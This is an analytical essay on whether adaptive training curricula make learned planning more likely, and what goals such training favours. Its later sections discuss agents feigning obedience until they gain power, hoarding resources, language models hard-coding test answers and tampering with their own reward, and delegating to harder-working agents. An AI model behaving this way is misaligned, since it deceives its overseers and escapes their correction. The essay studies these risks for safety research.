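Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a separate agent with the same network design, trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man. This suggests that the design can learn to plan in more than one game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

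These results show that training can produce a planner suited to one set of rules, sometimes from a fixed collection of levels, but they are not evidence of general planning. To find a more general planner, researchers would need to train a single network on games with different rules and show that it uses the same internal procedure to compare possible futures in all of those games and in one it had not practised.

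## Experiments that compare adaptive with fixed training

To test directly whether adaptive training favours planning, researchers would train two copies of one network for equally long, choosing tasks based on current ability for only one of them. They would then look for plans inside both copies, as researchers have done with Sokoban agents. The closest experiments measure how well agents do on tasks they haven't practised, and many change several things at once. In a small version of the comparison, freezing the proposer in a system that writes its own problems usually lowered the solver's score by a few points, but only on a narrow range of problems.

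### Filtering an enormous space of tasks

DeepMind tried adaptive training on a much larger scale in 2021. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents in XLand, a simulated space with floors, ramps and movable objects. Each task combines a layout, a goal for every player and a set of other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees its own goal but not the other players' goals. A task lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is met.

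A program proposed tasks at random, and a filter selected the ones the agent would train on. The agent and a player that moved at random each tried the task ten times. The task passed if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. For example, one setting required the agent to beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten tries without ever scoring above 450. These thresholds also changed during training, because Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once and copied the settings of the more successful ones.

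In one experiment, agents started from scratch with this filter and a reward scheme that encouraged exploration. After 16 billion steps, they earned at least some reward on 84% of held-out tasks. Removing the filter reduced this share considerably, and agents with neither the filter nor the reward scheme learned nothing useful. In another experiment, agents began by copying a trained teacher and trained for 20 billion steps in total. Each agent was measured by the score it reached or exceeded on 90% of the test tasks, and removing only the filter lowered this score by about 65%.

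The unfiltered agents trained on random samples from a vast space of tasks rather than on a small fixed suite, so they were in no danger of running out of unsolved tasks. They spent their time on tasks that were far too hard or too easy. The result is therefore evidence that an agent needs suitable tasks, but it is little evidence of what happens once an agent has mastered a suite. A fixed collection that people had carefully graded by difficulty might have done much better than random sampling.

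Agents trained on filtered tasks could reuse some of what they had learned. Thirty minutes of further training on hand-made tasks raised their reward by 340% on average, while new networks given the same training earned no reward on most of those tasks. The hide-and-seek agents' earlier games had helped them much less on new tasks. But Stooke and colleagues didn't give the same test to agents trained on unfiltered tasks, so the benefit may come from broad experience rather than the filtering.

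Results were mixed on the hand-made tasks that seem to require planning. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing could have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when stuck. The agents failed on tasks that needed several ramps. They also fell into a chasm that they should have bridged, and couldn't get out. Training had never included a place with no escape, so they may have been following a heuristic that no longer worked, although a planner with the wrong model of chasms would have fallen in too.

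### Learning within a few trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's next version of XLand, which had hidden rules that an agent could discover only by experimenting. Bringing two objects together might replace both with a third, possibly the one the agent needed, while other combinations could make the task unsolvable. The system could express more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. The agent, called AdA, got several trials at each task and kept its memory between them, but its network weights stayed fixed during testing. Its score was the reward it earned in the last trial.

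Bauer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training tasks from a large pool:

- Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance, whatever AdA could do.
- No-op filtering compared AdA with a player that did nothing. AdA tried each task ten times, and the task passed only if its scores varied, differed enough from the idle player's, and reached 40% of the trial's length in at most five tries.
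- Prioritised level replay kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA predicted its future reward badly. It used only the errors from the last trial, because errors in earlier ones might merely reflect exploration.

Both adaptive methods clearly beat uniform sampling, on the first trial and after several. Level replay did best, and its lead over no-op filtering was larger when AdA had more trials. The adaptive methods also did better for the same amount of computation, even though they spend some of it testing tasks. Bauer and colleagues present these results as curves, each from a single training run, though they report little variation between runs. The curves show the direction of the effect fairly clearly, but not its exact size.

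The selected tasks gradually became more complex, with more rules to discover, although neither method was designed to increase complexity. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved from one trial to the next about as quickly as human players did. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

These tests measured fast adaptation, which an agent might achieve without planning. It could try combinations until one worked and then repeat that one more efficiently, without comparing the likely consequences of different experiments. AdA's scores give no sign of such a comparison. The network is told how many trials are left, and an agent that planned across trials might accept a lower score in the first of eight if exploring would help later, but AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether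 it had one trial or eight.

This isn't conclusive, because the same behaviour may be best in both cases on these tasks. Bauer and colleagues also point out that training may have discouraged such sacrifices, since it rewarded every trial and discounted later rewards. The training algorithm also made AdA learn to predict rewards and values up to four steps ahead, so researchers who found a world model inside AdA couldn't credit it to the choice of tasks alone.

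### Variety with the same filter

Adaptive methods usually change both which tasks an agent trains on and how many. Bauer and colleagues separated the two by training agents on pools of 200 million or 25 billion tasks, with no-op filtering in both cases. The small pool combined 4,000 layouts with 50,000 games, and the large one combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games. Networks of the same size did better on unseen tasks after training on the larger pool. The improvement was greatest on the tasks where agents did worst, and the larger of two networks improved more.

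AdA practised each accepted task for 30 episodes of up to six trials, so by a rough calculation it trained on no more than about a million tasks in the 25 billion steps of this experiment. It would rarely have met exactly the same task twice in either pool. But in the smaller pool, of 200 million tasks, it would have met each layout hundreds of times, in combination with different games, and each game many times. This repetition may have let it learn habits that suited those particular layouts and games, which could explain why 200 million tasks were too few.

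Another experiment varied the layouts while keeping the number of tasks roughly equal. One set of agents trained in thousands of layouts, and another in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects. In the varied layouts, performance kept improving with network size up to the largest network tested, which had 75 million parameters in its main component. In the empty room, performance started to fall when that component had more than 42 million. The two sets had learned from different teachers, so the layouts may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a large network needs tasks that are complicated as well as numerous.

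These results fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour general methods over separate heuristics. They support it only indirectly, since heuristics that apply more widely could also improve scores on unseen tasks.

### A robot hand that adapted

In 2019, OpenAI combined an adaptive curriculum with fast adaptation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Its method, automatic domain randomisation, started with a single simulated environment. It widened the ranges of properties such as friction and cube size whenever the network performed well at their current extremes. OpenAI hoped that a network trained in so many simulated worlds would handle the real one as just another variation.

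There was good evidence that the network used its memory to adapt. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a test, the hand turned the cube more slowly and then sped up again, as though the network were relearning how this particular hand and cube behaved. Bauer and colleagues note that the project concerned one specific transfer from simulation to a robot rather than a generally capable agent. The project is also weak evidence of learned planning, because a conventional solving program worked out which faces to turn, while the network learned how to move the fingers.

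### Language models playing small games

An XLand agent starts with no knowledge of its world, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-play at simple games could improve such a model's reasoning on other tasks. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward only at the end of the game, and the training contained no mathematics problems.

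They compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
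| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play gave every model a higher average score than imitation did, though Llama did better with imitation on two of the benchmarks. The imitation models copied moves from a fixed collection, while the self-play models learned by reinforcement from their own wins and losses, so the advantage may come from the training method rather than from an opponent that improves.

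Liu and colleagues therefore also ran something closer to a direct test of self-play, using reinforcement learning against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first and then levelled off, while the model trained by self-play kept improving and ended higher.

The explanation is less certain. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50.9% and 52.3%. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a static opponent and the steady one as continued learning. But successful learning against a fixed opponent should also raise the win rate, and nearly equal copies win about half their games whether or not they are improving.

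Reward saturation can't explain why training against Gemini levelled off, either. At a win rate of 62.5%, the learnability score is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the model should still have had plenty of signal. It may have learned tricks that worked only against Gemini. It also won no games at the start, which probably wasted some of its training. If either explanation is right, the benefit of self-play is real but comes from a wider range of opponents or an easier start rather than from ever-rising difficulty.

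The games left little room for difficulty to rise, since tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are solved. Yet self-play at Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 34.0 to 43.4, and using all three games added only another 1.1 points. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained much less, with Llama improving by 2.0 points and the DeepSeek model by 1.4. Much of the larger improvement probably came from drawing out abilities that the base models already had. Liu and colleagues also found that gains began to level off with longer training.

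The written reasoning contains something like planning. In one poker example, the model works out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, and decides to fold. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to search for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Liu and colleagues did not report the same counts for models trained against fixed opponents, so they can't attribute these patterns to the improving opponent.

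Self-play could also eliminate written reasoning. The first player in a game may have an advantage, so Liu and colleagues measured each side's rewards against a separate average. When they removed this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The opponent was still a copy of the model, so an evenly matched opponent wasn't enough to preserve the habit of comparing options.

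### Adjusting the difficulty of each exercise

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) changes the difficulty of problems more directly. It uses 400 hand-written programs, called environments, that generate problems for a language model and check its answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku, and finding a path that visits every point of a network once. The top difficulty level in each environment starts at 0 and rises by one when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts at that level right. Training draws from the four highest levels reached so far, so the easiest problems gradually drop out.

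Zeng and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and on multiplication. Using the same training algorithm, they compared the adaptive rule with fixed ranges of difficulty levels: 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. With the easiest range, the share of problems that produced a mixture of right and wrong answers eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, which is an example of reward saturation on a fixed suite. The wider ranges still provided some signal, but from a smaller share of problems than the adaptive rule did.

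On new problems of the same kind, the adaptive rule did at least as well as the 0–20 range, even though the test used nearly that same range. The 0–100 range was a weak comparison, at least for sorting. A list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is about 20 at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could not finish the longest lists.

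Next, they trained four models on 256 environments at once. By step 400, the highest level the adaptive rule had reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. On problems from 50 environments the models had never practised, training on levels 0–20 in every environment gave consistently worse results than the adaptive rule.

That comparison has a weakness too. The test problems came from levels 0–4, which made up only about a quarter of the fixed training range, while adaptive training started with easy problems and used them for much of the run. A fixed range of 0–4, or a separate range tuned to each environment, would have been a stronger baseline. Zeng and colleagues argue that tuning hundreds of ranges by hand is impractical, which is a good reason to use the adaptive rule. But the experiment mainly shows the value of matching difficulty to the model, and doesn't establish how much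 the difficulty has to keep changing.

They also varied the number of environments, always using the adaptive rule. For all four models, results on unseen environments improved steadily as the number of training environments rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single environment can already produce unlimited problems of unlimited difficulty, so fresh problems and rising difficulty were not enough for the best transfer. This experiment is the language-model counterpart of AdA's larger task pool, and it supports the view that variety matters separately from difficulty.

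*RLVE* reports further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 adaptive environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, whereas another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by only 0.49. The model could still learn, but the adaptive environments also introduced new kinds of problems, and the experiment had no third model trained on the same environments at fixed difficulty. The new problems may therefore account for much of the gain.

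### One problem, over and over

Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, and it ended with about the same average test score as a model trained on roughly 1,200 problems. If progress required new or harder tasks, the single-problem model should have stopped improving almost at once. This result is the most serious objection to treating rising benchmark scores as evidence for adaptive curricula.

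Occasional failures and the bonus for varied outputs explain part of this. The model also seems to have learned much of the mathematics already, and training made it use that knowledge more reliably.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked better than individual natural ones, and the method beat training on larger datasets across various benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the skills and structure in a problem may matter more than the number of problems. If so, a single rich problem may provide some of the variety that other researchers get from many environments.

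These findings conflict less with the XLand results than they seem to. The XLand agents had to learn to move, recognise objects and pursue goals from scratch, and without suitable tasks they learned almost nothing. Language models already have many abilities that a little training can bring out. Adaptive curricula may matter more once training has brought those abilities out, which would fit the model in *RLVE* that had stopped improving on its old problems. Researchers could check this by training one such model on adaptive environments and another on a single new problem.

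### What the comparisons measured

These experiments measured performance, as the table shows, and none compared the internal plans of matched networks trained on adaptive and fixed tasks. The Sokoban work has made such a test fairly practical. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same levels, one in random order and the other in an order that depends on its success rate. They could then compare how accurately probes decode each copy's plans, whether changing those plans changes its moves, and how much it gains from extra time before moving.

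| Comparison | Held equal | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand: filtered or random tasks | Other parts of the training method | Score reached on 90% of test tasks | About 65% lower with random tasks |
| AdA: level replay, filtered or random tasks | Pool of tasks | Last-trial score on unseen tasks | Replay best, random worst |
| AdA: 25 billion or 200 million tasks | Network size, filter and training steps | Last-trial score on unseen tasks | Larger pool better |
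| SPIRAL: self-play or imitation | Starting model and games | Eight reasoning benchmarks | 44.5 or 39.7 for the 4B Qwen model |
| SPIRAL: self-play or fixed opponents | Reinforcement learning on games | Games and reasoning benchmarks | Self-play ended higher |
| RLVE: adaptive or fixed difficulty | Model and 256 environments | Accuracy in 50 unseen environments | Adaptive better |
| RLVE: 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments | Model and adaptive rule | Accuracy in 50 unseen environments | More environments better |
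| One problem or about 1,200 | Starting model | Mathematics benchmarks | About equal |

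## What kind of goals this training favours

If adaptive training does produce an agent that plans, its safety depends partly on what it plans for. When Sutskever wrote in 2017 that self-play would push agents to improve "without bound", he was describing a pressure to become more intelligent. That pressure is part of the training process, and AlphaGo is the clearest example of an agent that trained under it without ending up with unlimited goals.

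### AlphaGo's small wins

According to Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper on the original AlphaGo, self-play adjusted the policy towards winning games, whereas earlier training had only taught it to predict expert moves. A win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. As its opponent improved, AlphaGo needed more skill to earn the same fixed reward for a win.

In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) explain that programs of this type maximise the probability of winning without taking the score margin into account. Once ahead, they tend to give away points with second-rate moves, and many of their wins are narrow. If two moves both lead to an almost certain win, the search has little basis for choosing the one that gains ten more points.

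A follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), measured this on a 9 × 9 board with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Two strong amateurs scored 20 of its wins against a weak opponent and 20 games by a program designed to seek larger wins. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and the other program by 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 55% of Leela Zero's games and 90% of the other program's. Leela Zero still won more games overall.

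Morandin and colleagues note that using the margin of victory as the reward makes programs weaker. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.4. Another wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +5. A program that maximised the average margin would choose the second move and lose 70% of its games. AlphaGo's bounded reward therefore also produced better play.

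### A bounded reward can still reward more effort

AlphaGo chooses moves that make a win more likely, regardless of how many points it wins by. An agent that maximises its expected reward always gains by making success more likely, even if the reward for success is fixed.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for putting twenty boxes on a shelf, and is 99% sure that it has finished. Counting the boxes again would raise this to 99.9%, and then installing a second camera would raise it to 99.99%. The first step adds 0.009 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if effort isn't penalised, the agent should take both steps and then look for a third. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, it would count once more and stop. The upper limit on the reward makes each further step less valuable, but the agent stops because of the penalty.

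An agent meant to stop at "good enough", which researchers call a satisficer, needs a different rule, such as accepting any plan that is at least 99% likely to work. The difference hardly matters in Go, where the rules only let AlphaGo place stones, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that can buy equipment or use other people's computers.

Adaptive curricula may make this worse in one respect. On an easy task, a quick attempt and a thorough one usually both succeed, so neither has an advantage. A curriculum that keeps the success rate near one half replaces those tasks with ones where extra effort often decides the result. The agent then gets a lot of practice at persisting and little at recognising that it has done enough. This follows from how the curricula choose tasks, but none of the experiments comparing adaptive with fixed training measured it. A penalty for time or computation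 would favour stopping sooner.

### Motives that were useful throughout

Richard Ngo described a more specific worry in 2020. He imagined agents competing for food in a rich simulated world. To get more food, they might work out the physics of the simulation, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The designers would care far more about these skills than about the food. They would then briefly train the agents on useful work, much as people learn a profession in a few years after a very long evolutionary history.

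The long competitive phase could also instil dangerous motives. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost any situation the agents met, so training would reinforce them throughout. If developers then trained such an agent to run a company and penalised it for hoarding, it could lose its desire for resources, or it could realise that it would get more of them in the long run by feigning obedience until it had more power. Ngo thought the second more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first means removing a motive that training had strengthened for a very long time.

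Ngo's argument applies to some forms of self-play much more than others. A Go player has nothing to gather beyond territory on the board, and each game starts with an empty board. OpenAI Five did collect resources, and its designers rewarded it directly for doing so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, is about reward functions like this, which mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it.

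No experiment has shown the whole sequence, from competition to a lasting motive to feigned obedience. The hide-and-seek agents give some reason to doubt it, since after hundreds of millions of games, their practice at building shelters did not help them learn another building task. If skills stay tied to the original game, motives might too. But those agents were far less capable than the ones Ngo had in mind, and could not have reasoned about their own training.

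Ngo later put less weight on competition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that very capable systems trained like today's models could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward and could acquire misaligned goals that generalise.

### Hard problems and persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, don't rely on competition between agents. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it feels anything.

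Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that solving hard enough problems requires initiative and persistence. Some cures may need only good intuitions about drugs, but curing ageing would probably require an AI that decides what it needs to know, designs its own experiments and carries on when they fail. They argue that companies will keep reinforcing persistence as they train for success on harder problems. They think this has already begun with OpenAI's o1, which showed unexpected drive in a computer-security exercise although it was trained on general puzzles rather than hacking.

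An agent can also persist in pursuing the wrong goal. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they developed separate desires for hot meals, sharp tools and friends. These desires helped them have descendants for a long time, until people invented birth control.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, make a similar case about automating scientific projects. Success in this work depends on outcomes and requires overcoming new and varied obstacles, so they expect any AI that can do it to be well described as pursuing goals. These are much the same conditions under which heuristics should fail and planning should help.

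I find the step from hard problems to persistence fairly convincing, but persistence within a task is compatible with a limited goal.

A chess program plays for every advantage until the game ends and then does nothing. For an agent to want without limit, its goal would also have to extend beyond the task. Training can reward persistence without an adaptive curriculum, since a fixed set of sufficiently hard problems would do so too. An adaptive curriculum mainly ensures that the supply of hard problems does not run out.

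### What reward reinforces

One reply is that reward shapes an agent without becoming what it wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner argues that because the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any desire to have it pressed.

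Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it.

Turner's argument is a good answer to the claim that endless training for reward must produce an agent that endlessly seeks reward. It is a much weaker answer to Ngo's worry, because gathering resources goes along with reward and training could reinforce it. Turner, like Yudkowsky and Soares, uses evolution to show that a trained mind needn't adopt the objective that shaped it, but his argument leaves open whether the goals it does acquire are modest.

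Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which train a policy without using a world model to plan. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern's objection that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. AlphaZero seems to be one of them, since its hand-written search looks for moves with the best predicted result, but it optimises only the result of a single game.

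Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, distinguishes two behaviours that people often confuse. Language models frequently find unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into their code, but they very rarely interfere with the reward itself. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

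A reply to the follow-up suggests a middle position, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to "want" to solve the task and sometimes use strange new methods that training never rewarded. What they treat as solving the task is often closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. Such a model would not be maximising reward for its own sake, but it might be unsafe for similar reasons.

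### When the goal changes with every task

Varied tasks might teach an agent to pursue whatever goal it is given instead of giving it one fixed drive. A Go program always has the same goal, so training can build that goal into its weights. An XLand agent might have to hold a purple sphere in one task and stay out of sight in the next. An agent that always sought purple spheres would fail most of its tasks, so training should favour one that reads its current goal and pursues it.

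Variety removes only the drives that help in some tasks and hurt in others. If tools or money help with nearly every goal, a drive to collect them survives, and the agent can follow instructions and still hoard. Turner notes that varied tasks also have reward in common. Solving mazes and writing sonnets need different skills, but thinking about how to get reward could help with both, so a broad curriculum might reinforce it more consistently than any particular skill. Turner adds that training would select just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

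A curriculum meant to produce an agent that stops at "good enough" would need tasks in which collecting more resources than necessary lowers the reward, because changing the goal is not enough if more resources always help.

### Narrower tasks and gentler training

Hubinger and colleagues suggest, based on their theoretical model, keeping each system's tasks highly restricted so that search offers less advantage over heuristics. Many narrow services could together do the work of one general agent, and might remain competitive with it. The Sokoban agents are evidence against relying on restricted tasks to prevent planning, since they learned to plan from a single game, though their plans concerned only boxes and squares. Restricting tasks may therefore limit what an agent can pursue, but the agent could still spend unlimited effort on its narrow task.

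Ngo ranked four kinds of training from most to least dangerous: competition between agents, general tasks in large simulations, limited tasks such as games, and answering questions. He guessed that the more dangerous kinds make it easier to develop general intelligence, so he suggested that an agent could begin with competition and move to safer training once it was competent. This would work if safer training is difficult mainly at the start, and if the agent doesn't keep dangerous traits from the earlier stages.

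Ngo was very unsure about the second condition, and his own argument about the company-running agent counts against it. He suggested finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals and removing it before the next stage. That may be hard to do without also removing useful abilities. In the Sokoban network, erasing the channels that stored plans also removed much of the agent's ability to solve levels. Language model developers have mostly trained in the opposite order, from predicting text to reinforcement learning on longer tasks. If the switch worked, the later stages could reward bounded goals, but they would still have to teach the agent when to stop.

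Ngo also proposed putting human instructions inside the training environment, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, such as telling them to give food away. They could even be ones that no one would give in the real world, because the aim is to teach obedience itself. One instruction could be "Stop when the shelf is full", so this proposal addresses "good enough" more directly than the others.

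One objection is that the agents might learn to obey only because obedience keeps them alive and supplied, which is the feigned obedience that Ngo originally feared. He agreed that this was a concern, but hoped it would help to introduce instructions early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end, and to choose instructions that directly oppose the agents' first motives. He offered no experiment for either proposal.

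### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

The proposal with the most evidence uses an adaptive curriculum to correct the agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

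They proved that ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels can leave this error in place. Suppose that 1% of training levels reveal the difference, and that training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return. Returns run from 0 to 1, so a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within that margin. If 95% of the levels it meets later reveal the difference, and heading for the corner lowers its return by 0.8 on each, its average return will be 0.76 below the best possible.

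A generator that maximises regret would concentrate on the revealing levels, where the mouse loses most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can identify which level it is on and its worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the minimum, its return is within 0.02 of the maximum on any mixture of levels the generator can produce.

They tested this on three grid-world tasks, varying the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

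| Task | Usual training levels | Mistaken goal | Share of revealing levels that fixed training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

One study compared fixed training with two regret-based methods, replay and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used either a practical estimate of regret, based on the agent's best return so far on the level, or an exact calculation of the best possible return. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing. ACCEL with the exact calculation succeeded in all three tasks at every share of revealing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

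With the practical estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than fixed training in Keys and Chests. This task is the closest to Ngo's worry, because the mistake is to keep gathering a resource after it stops being useful. Levels that reveal this mistake had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, and the estimate understated how much better it could have done.

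A curriculum based on the learnability score might also miss revealing levels, because the score is zero on any level where the mouse never reaches the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test one, but think it could help if it includes enough revealing levels.

Their approach assumes that the generator can produce revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. When training contained no revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The correctness of the reward matters most for teaching an agent to stop at "good enough". If collecting extra keys doesn't lower the reward, an agent that collects them incurs no regret, and the generator gets no signal to correct it. The designer has to decide how much is enough and make the reward fall beyond that point. The generator could then look for levels where the agent is likely to overshoot.

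### Whether the agent would stay lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar scheme in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in which developers build practice environments that penalise an AI for working too hard. They expect it to produce only a "surface patch", because they think planning that pushes towards an outcome is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little, stops, and also avoids building anything else that pushes harder. They also doubt that companies would try this, and say in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that laboratories have already retrained somewhat lazy models to push harder.

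*Can we just make it lazy?* also argues that a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a hard-working one and hand over the job. A rule that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success would accept that plan too. The designer could penalise this delegation, but the agent would have to apply the lesson to kinds that never came up in training.

This is a prediction about systems much more capable than any researchers have tested this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares support it with analogies and general reasoning, not experiments. The cheese experiments show that a curriculum can correct a mistaken goal in situations its generator can produce. A maze generator can move the cheese or add keys, but it can't produce a maze where the mouse can build another mouse.
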